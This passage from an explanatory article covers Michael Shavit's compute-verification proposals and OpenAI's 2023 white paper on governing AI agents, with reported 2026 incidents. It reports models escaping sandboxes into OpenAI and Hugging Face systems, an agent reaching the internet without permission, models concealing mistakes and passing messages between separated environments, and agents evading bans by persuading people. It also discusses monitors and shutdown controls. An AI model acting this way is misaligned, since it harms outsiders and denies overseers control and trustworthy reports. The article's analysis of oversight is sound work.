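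| Proof of training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating declared work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitoring equipment outside the chip | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tamper-proof cameras in data centres | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licences that a chip needs in order to run | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The main addition is evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's firmware. One scheme by Harack and colleagues would install simple, single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides have verified. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the report, some agreements could be verified with existing hardware.

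### Hidden sites and cheaper training

Shavit's inspectors draw chips at random from the directory, wherever the chips are. Spreading training over many sites, which critics of compute monitoring often point out is possible, therefore doesn't defeat the inspections as long as the chips are registered. Unregistered chips are a much bigger problem, and small sites are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated what a site of each size looks like from outside. The training times below are simple arithmetic from the H100's peak rate, so real runs would take perhaps two or three times as long.

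| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible signs | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 12 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 116 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 1,160 | 116 |

Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW if nobody tries to hide them. That estimate is based on one classifier, which found every such site in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could go undetected if deliberately concealed.

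The strictest proposal examined bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that a container of chips could exceed within a year. Two others set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, which only a very large secret site could reach. Compute monitoring is therefore much more credible as a check on the largest runs than as a way to stop everyone from building a moderately capable model.

Algorithmic progress weakens the compute proposal even for large runs, because developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over three years. Shavit expected this, but argued that the newest and least understood capabilities would probably still appear in the largest runs. The growth of those runs supports him so far. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the compute used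 to train frontier AI has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. But if a rule's compute threshold rises with the largest runs, the rule stops covering older capabilities, even those that turn out to be dangerous.

### Work that isn't ordinary training

Reinforcement learning is hard to check for a different reason. The model produces much of its own training data by attempting tasks, so the Prover can't commit to the data before training starts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this among the limits of the method by Choi and colleagues. Liu and Sharma's software might avoid the problem because it logs each batch when the model uses it, but they tested it only on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

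Developers also spend a great deal of compute on inference (running finished models). Shavit thought snapshots could cover this too, since the weights sit in the chip's memory either way. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* offers another approach, based on a property that inference workloads naturally have and frontier training cannot. A Verifier could confirm that no frontier model is being trained in a data centre without learning what the data centre is running instead.

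That wouldn't reveal whether the inference itself is dangerous. As Aaron Scher and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), verifying that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing harmful work, such as research towards superintelligence. Shavit's proposal is probably most dated in its focus on training, which was the obvious place to intervene when he wrote it.

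Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have flaws that would let their owners bypass remote monitoring. Shavit relied on physical inspection to catch tampering, but newer designs answer this objection better because they don't require trusting the chip at all. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that places taps on the network cables, has the operator commit to records of the traffic, and checks a random sample in an isolated facility. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. These designs replace Shavit's firmware but keep his idea of committing to records first and checking a random sample later.

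### Who would hold the power, and who would agree to it

A trusted cluster can keep a company's data from the Verifier, but it doesn't limit how a government uses its authority. Shavit argued that leaving personal computers alone leaves less room for authoritarian abuse, and that the public should also worry about companies that hold huge stocks of chips without oversight. This only partly answers the concern about government abuse, since frontier AI runs in the data centres that a government would monitor. The danger also grows with the Verifier's powers. Shavit's inspectors examine what has already happened, whereas four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill-switches for the chips.

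Every method depends on states wanting an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which may be the hardest part. Harack and colleagues see some room for progress, because governments are more willing to promise limits when they can tell whether their rivals are complying. They think verification of AI development in data centres could be ready within a few years with serious effort.

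Governments might not have that long in a crisis. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post, suggests crude interim measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that operators can't save new checkpoints. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to adapt their algorithms, unless AI speeds up the research.

### The proposals of 2026

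The measures closest to practical use track where chips are. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional software that lets data-centre operators see where their own chips are. A server can calculate a chip's maximum distance by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light. A reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. The Verifier would have to check that the reply came from the right chip and that nobody had copied its secret key. Location checks would help keep Shavit's chip directory accurate, but they wouldn't show what a chip is computing.

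In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. To enforce such a limit, a Verifier would need to know how much research AI systems are doing and how much compute they use for it. Much of that work is inference, which a cap on training runs would not cover.

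Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit in November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they understand their models better. He didn't say where the first limit should be. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, or piece of text, so lower is better. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

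A Verifier would first need an agreed scale for perplexity. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at roughly 0.99 and its latest models below 0.8, but perplexity as usually defined can't go below 1. The Verifier would also need test text that the model hasn't seen. Liang and colleagues have a protocol that would suit this, in which the developer commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the text, then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model.

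The protocol was designed to stop developers from exaggerating how good a model is. Under Pachocki's limit, a developer would want its model to look worse, and could submit a weaker one. The Verifier would therefore have to confirm that the submitted weights belong to the developer's most capable model. Shavit's snapshots could help, because a hash from a randomly chosen chip would reveal weights the developer had not declared.

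## What did the OpenAI white paper ask of those who build and use AI agents?

Shavit's work on compute deals with how developers train models, and his other main work is about what happens once people use them. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper from December 2023, sets out seven practices for keeping AI agents safe and accountable. Its lead authors were Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and Miles Brundage.

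"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. Agenticness has four components: how well a system adapts, how complex its goals are, how complex its environment is, and how far it can act without direct supervision.

| Component | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | How hard the goals would be for a person, and how wide their range is | Answering questions about law and programming takes more than sorting them by subject |
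| Environmental complexity | How varied the settings are, including the parties, tools and time involved | Playing every board game expertly takes more than playing chess |
| Adaptability | How well the system copes with the unexpected | Human customer service staff adapt better than a rule-based phone system |
| Independent execution | How reliably the system works without human help | A car that drives itself in some conditions needs less help than an ordinary one |

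No point on these scales separates agents from other software, and a high score doesn't imply that a system is conscious or has its own goals. Agents were still weak at the time. In a talk that OpenAI posted in April 2024, *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, Shavit described an agent that was told to improve its own code. It created a second agent with the same instruction, which created a third, and none of them did any work.

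Three parties shape what an agent does. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the product around the model, including its standing instructions, tools and interface. The user starts the agent and sets its goals. One organisation can have several roles. If a company builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI is the model developer, and the two companies share the role of deployer.

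### A plane ticket to Japan

Suppose a user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable. The deployer could have made the agent ask before paying, and the user could have not given a credit card to a system known to make mistakes. The airline could also have insisted on a person's consent. Each can therefore blame the others, and the loss may fall on someone who couldn't reasonably have prevented it.

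Shavit and colleagues want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. Someone who expects to pay for accidents, they argue, will try to prevent them. To work out who should be accountable, they want society to agree on what a careful developer, deployer and user should each do. After an accident, people could then check which of them had failed to do it. Regulators, insurers and courts could all use the same standards.

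In his talk, Shavit compared this with a real case. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a bereavement discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible. The airline lost, which Shavit thought was obviously right. But he didn't want judges alone to set the rules, especially as agents move from giving information to taking actions.

### The seven practices

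Shavit and colleagues say that the deployer or the user should check that an agent suits its task before relying on it, by testing it in conditions as close as possible to real use. Testing parts of the task separately also helps. One early deployer, which was building an agent to fix problems with cloud services, had separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. But an agent can pass all of these tests and still fail at the whole task, because rare errors add up over many steps.

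As an example, with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If mistakes are independent and one mistake ruins the task, the agent has a 37 percent chance (0.99 to the power 100) of completing a 100-step task. At 99.9 percent per step, the chance is 90 percent for 100 steps but 37 percent for 1,000. To complete 95 percent of 100-step tasks, the agent must get about 99.95 percent of steps right, and a tester would have to see about 5,800 steps in a row without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that it does. Agents that correct their own mistakes do better.

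Since testing can't rule out failure, the deployer should also limit what the agent may do. Some actions, such as controlling weapons, might be off limits. Others, such as large irreversible payments, would need the user's approval. An agent could also pause after a set time until a person lets it continue. But people who must approve many actions quickly may start to approve everything. An agent can also get around a ban by persuading someone over email to take the forbidden action. Deployers can restrict its contact with the outside world by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. But Shavit and colleagues warned that existing sandboxes might not contain highly capable agents.

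The third practice, giving agents sensible default behaviour, falls mainly on the model developer. An agent should assume that users don't want it to spend their money unless they ask, prefer the least disruptive way of doing a job, and check with the user when the goal is unclear. But an agent that asks too many questions is tiresome to use and may draw out private information. It is also unclear who is responsible for the defaults when a deployer uses a model in a product its developer didn't foresee.

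Deployers should make the agent's activity legible by showing users a ledger of its actions and, where possible, its reasoning. Language models can reason in ordinary text, known as a chain of thought, so a user may be able to spot a mistake before it does any damage. But the text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision, and an agent may produce thousands of words for each action. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards doesn't solve this, because it is likely to make up a plausible reason.

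Either the deployer or the user can run a second AI system that monitors the agent, reading what people have no time to read. Shavit called this automatic monitoring the most promising of the seven practices. If the monitor is the same model as the agent and reads everything the agent writes, it may double the cost of running the agent. A smaller model is cheaper but may miss more. Malicious text that hijacks the agent can also hijack a similar monitor, so Shavit liked an audience member's suggestion to use another company's model as the monitor. Monitoring also creates privacy risks, and governments could abuse it.

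Attributability means people who deal with an agent can find out who is behind it. For high-stakes dealings, the deployer would give the agent an identifier linked to an accountable person, and the agent could prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key. Shavit and colleagues wanted many ordinary uses to stay anonymous. They expected criminals to forge identities, and they acknowledged that a hacking victim gets no chance to ask for the identifier of an agent that helped in the attack.

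Finally, users should be able to stop an agent at any time, along with any other agents it has started. The deployer has to build the mechanism. The data-centre operator or chip owner can act as a backstop, much as Shavit later suggested in his thread on superintelligence. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. For example, if it has invited two of five people to a meeting, someone needs to tell those two that the meeting may not happen. The agent could prepare a message in advance, but for a complicated task the clean-up might need another agent. Shavit told his audience that an agent should avoid actions that nobody can undo, unless people are prepared never to switch it off. He found it strange that hardly anyone was working on the engineering involved.

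### Effects that no single party controls

Even if everyone follows the practices, wide use of agents can have effects that nobody chose. The white paper covers four such effects. One is that companies may adopt agents before the agents are reliable because they fear their competitors already have. If one software company lets agents write code without supervision, others may follow, and all of them end up with security flaws.

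Agents may also displace workers, because they can take on tasks too irregular for earlier automation. They might make other workers more productive and give small firms expertise they couldn't afford before, but people with less access to technology could fall behind. In computer security, agents would make systems less secure if they multiplied attacks while defenders still relied on people to respond, and more secure if they made the response cheaper.

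The fourth effect is correlated failure. Suppose a lender's chatbots fail in 1 percent of cases and a few employees deal with those. If every chatbot runs on the same model, one flaw can stop them all at once, leaving the staff with a hundred times their usual work. Managers will find it hard to justify paying for spare staff, because nothing in ordinary operation suggests the extra people are needed.

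The paper lists more than 30 open questions about the practices. To get help with them, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues announced an OpenAI research grant programme offering $10,000 to $100,000 per grant. The programme has closed, according to its announcement page, which does not list the recipients. In his talk, Shavit said OpenAI had awarded the grants and was looking forward to the results.

### What later guidance kept and added

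By 2026 agents were in wide use, and many organisations had written guidance for them. A companion report to Casper and Mindermann's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* combines this guidance into ten principles. It cites the white paper when discussing how to limit agents' actions, keep a ledger for users and shut agents down. The table matches the seven practices with the closest principles.

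| White paper (2023) | Singapore companion report (2026) |
|---|---|
| Testing suitability | Validated deployment |
| Limiting actions and requiring approval | Least privilege, human oversight |
| Default behaviour | No separate principle |
| Legible activity | Legibility, auditability |
| Automatic monitoring | Runtime assurance |
| Attributability | Traceable identity |
| Interruptibility | Interruptibility |
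| No separate practice | Adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability |

The overlap is considerable, but any experienced engineer might have written much of the list, and Shavit said that none of it should surprise people who build such systems. Casper and Mindermann present the white paper as requiring that agents be unable to interfere with a shutdown, but Shavit and colleagues wrote only that this "could be" an important principle.

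The later guidance is more specific about permissions. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its current task needs, and loses it when the task changes. Kill switches should run outside the agent's software, where the agent can't tamper with them. The companion report also covers groups of agents, though it describes them as a largely unsolved problem. Shavit admitted his team had not examined them in much depth.

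Evidence from companies that make agents supports the warning that human approval can become a rubber stamp. Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, told the US government that users get used to confirmation requests and stop reading them. Microsoft recommended sending people only the uncertain or high-impact decisions. Anthropic's data on its own agents are more encouraging. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be supervising differently rather than giving up, but the data don't show how many harmful actions they catch.

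In practice, most agent developers share little information about safety, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents.

### OpenAI's own agents in 2026

Events at OpenAI in 2026 supported the warning about sandboxes. In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and strengthened its controls. On 20 September another agent reached the internet without permission, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

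Testing before release had also missed problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long tasks that failed in new ways once staff began to use it, which led the company to suspend their access. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported that models had concealed mistakes and passed messages between training environments that were supposed to be separate. The white paper had included a similar problem among its open questions, namely how monitors could spot an agent that stores information online for a later session.

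OpenAI's monitoring worked fairly well in September. It detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), and the model ran for about two and a half hours after the alert. Staff were unsure whether to stop the run before someone did, as 罗 reported in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

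In November, OpenAI described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central system can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It works on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI is trying to remove the delay, which arises because the infrastructure briefly stores permissions to run. Output from frontier models also stops if the central system fails.

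This is close to what Shavit and colleagues had in mind, but the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, and most of the delay in September came before that. So the more important safeguard is the automatic one, which stops a job when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The white paper had suggested such a mechanism, comparing it to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices plunge. OpenAI already had an automatic stop in September, so its reliability matters more than its speed.

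The white paper also asked how anyone could test a sandbox without risking a real escape. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment, behind several layers of isolation. It also monitors all use of frontier models in research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* puts the compute cost of that monitoring at 20%. This is well below the doubling that Shavit and colleagues feared, but still enough to tempt a company in a close race to skip the monitoring.

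### Voluntary practices from a company that sells agents

The white paper is not binding. Shavit and his co-authors explained that agents were too new for them to have strong views on how to assign accountability, and that they wanted to start a public discussion without steering it too much. In his talk, Shavit added that the market could do some of the enforcing, because users annoyed by careless agents can warn others, perhaps on a review site for agents.

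That might work for the plane ticket, where the customer bears the loss, but it works much less well when the victim is an outsider, as Hugging Face was. The white paper describes how competition could push companies to cut monitoring and adopt agents too soon, which is a good argument for rules that apply to all of them. *Frontier AI Regulation* had proposed outside enforcement for frontier models five months earlier.

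OpenAI has since moved in that direction. After the July incident, it proposed that governments require developers, deployers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for mandatory safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI still reports misbehaving agents voluntarily, and a member of its alignment team told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common standard for such reports.

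The white paper left out cybersecurity, a serious gap that its authors acknowledged. None of its seven practices protects an agent from being hijacked, and the authors expected that new ones would be needed for this. In his talk, Shavit said that alignment was changing too fast for fixed best practices, but he gave no separate reason for omitting security. CAISI later found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that exposed it to hijacking. In the July incident, by contrast, the agents were the intruders, a danger the white paper did cover in its discussion of sandboxes.

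*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* responds to the worry about self-interest by saying that "AI developers cannot answer these questions alone, nor should they". But of its seven practices, only the one on default behaviour falls mainly on the model developer. Most of the others fall on deployers and users, and the paper leaves open what developers should do during training. That division suits a company that sells models to other businesses, although OpenAI also deploys agents and would have to follow the same practices. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so responsibility was easy to assign, but the paper has no procedure for an outsider to check whether OpenAI had followed the practices.
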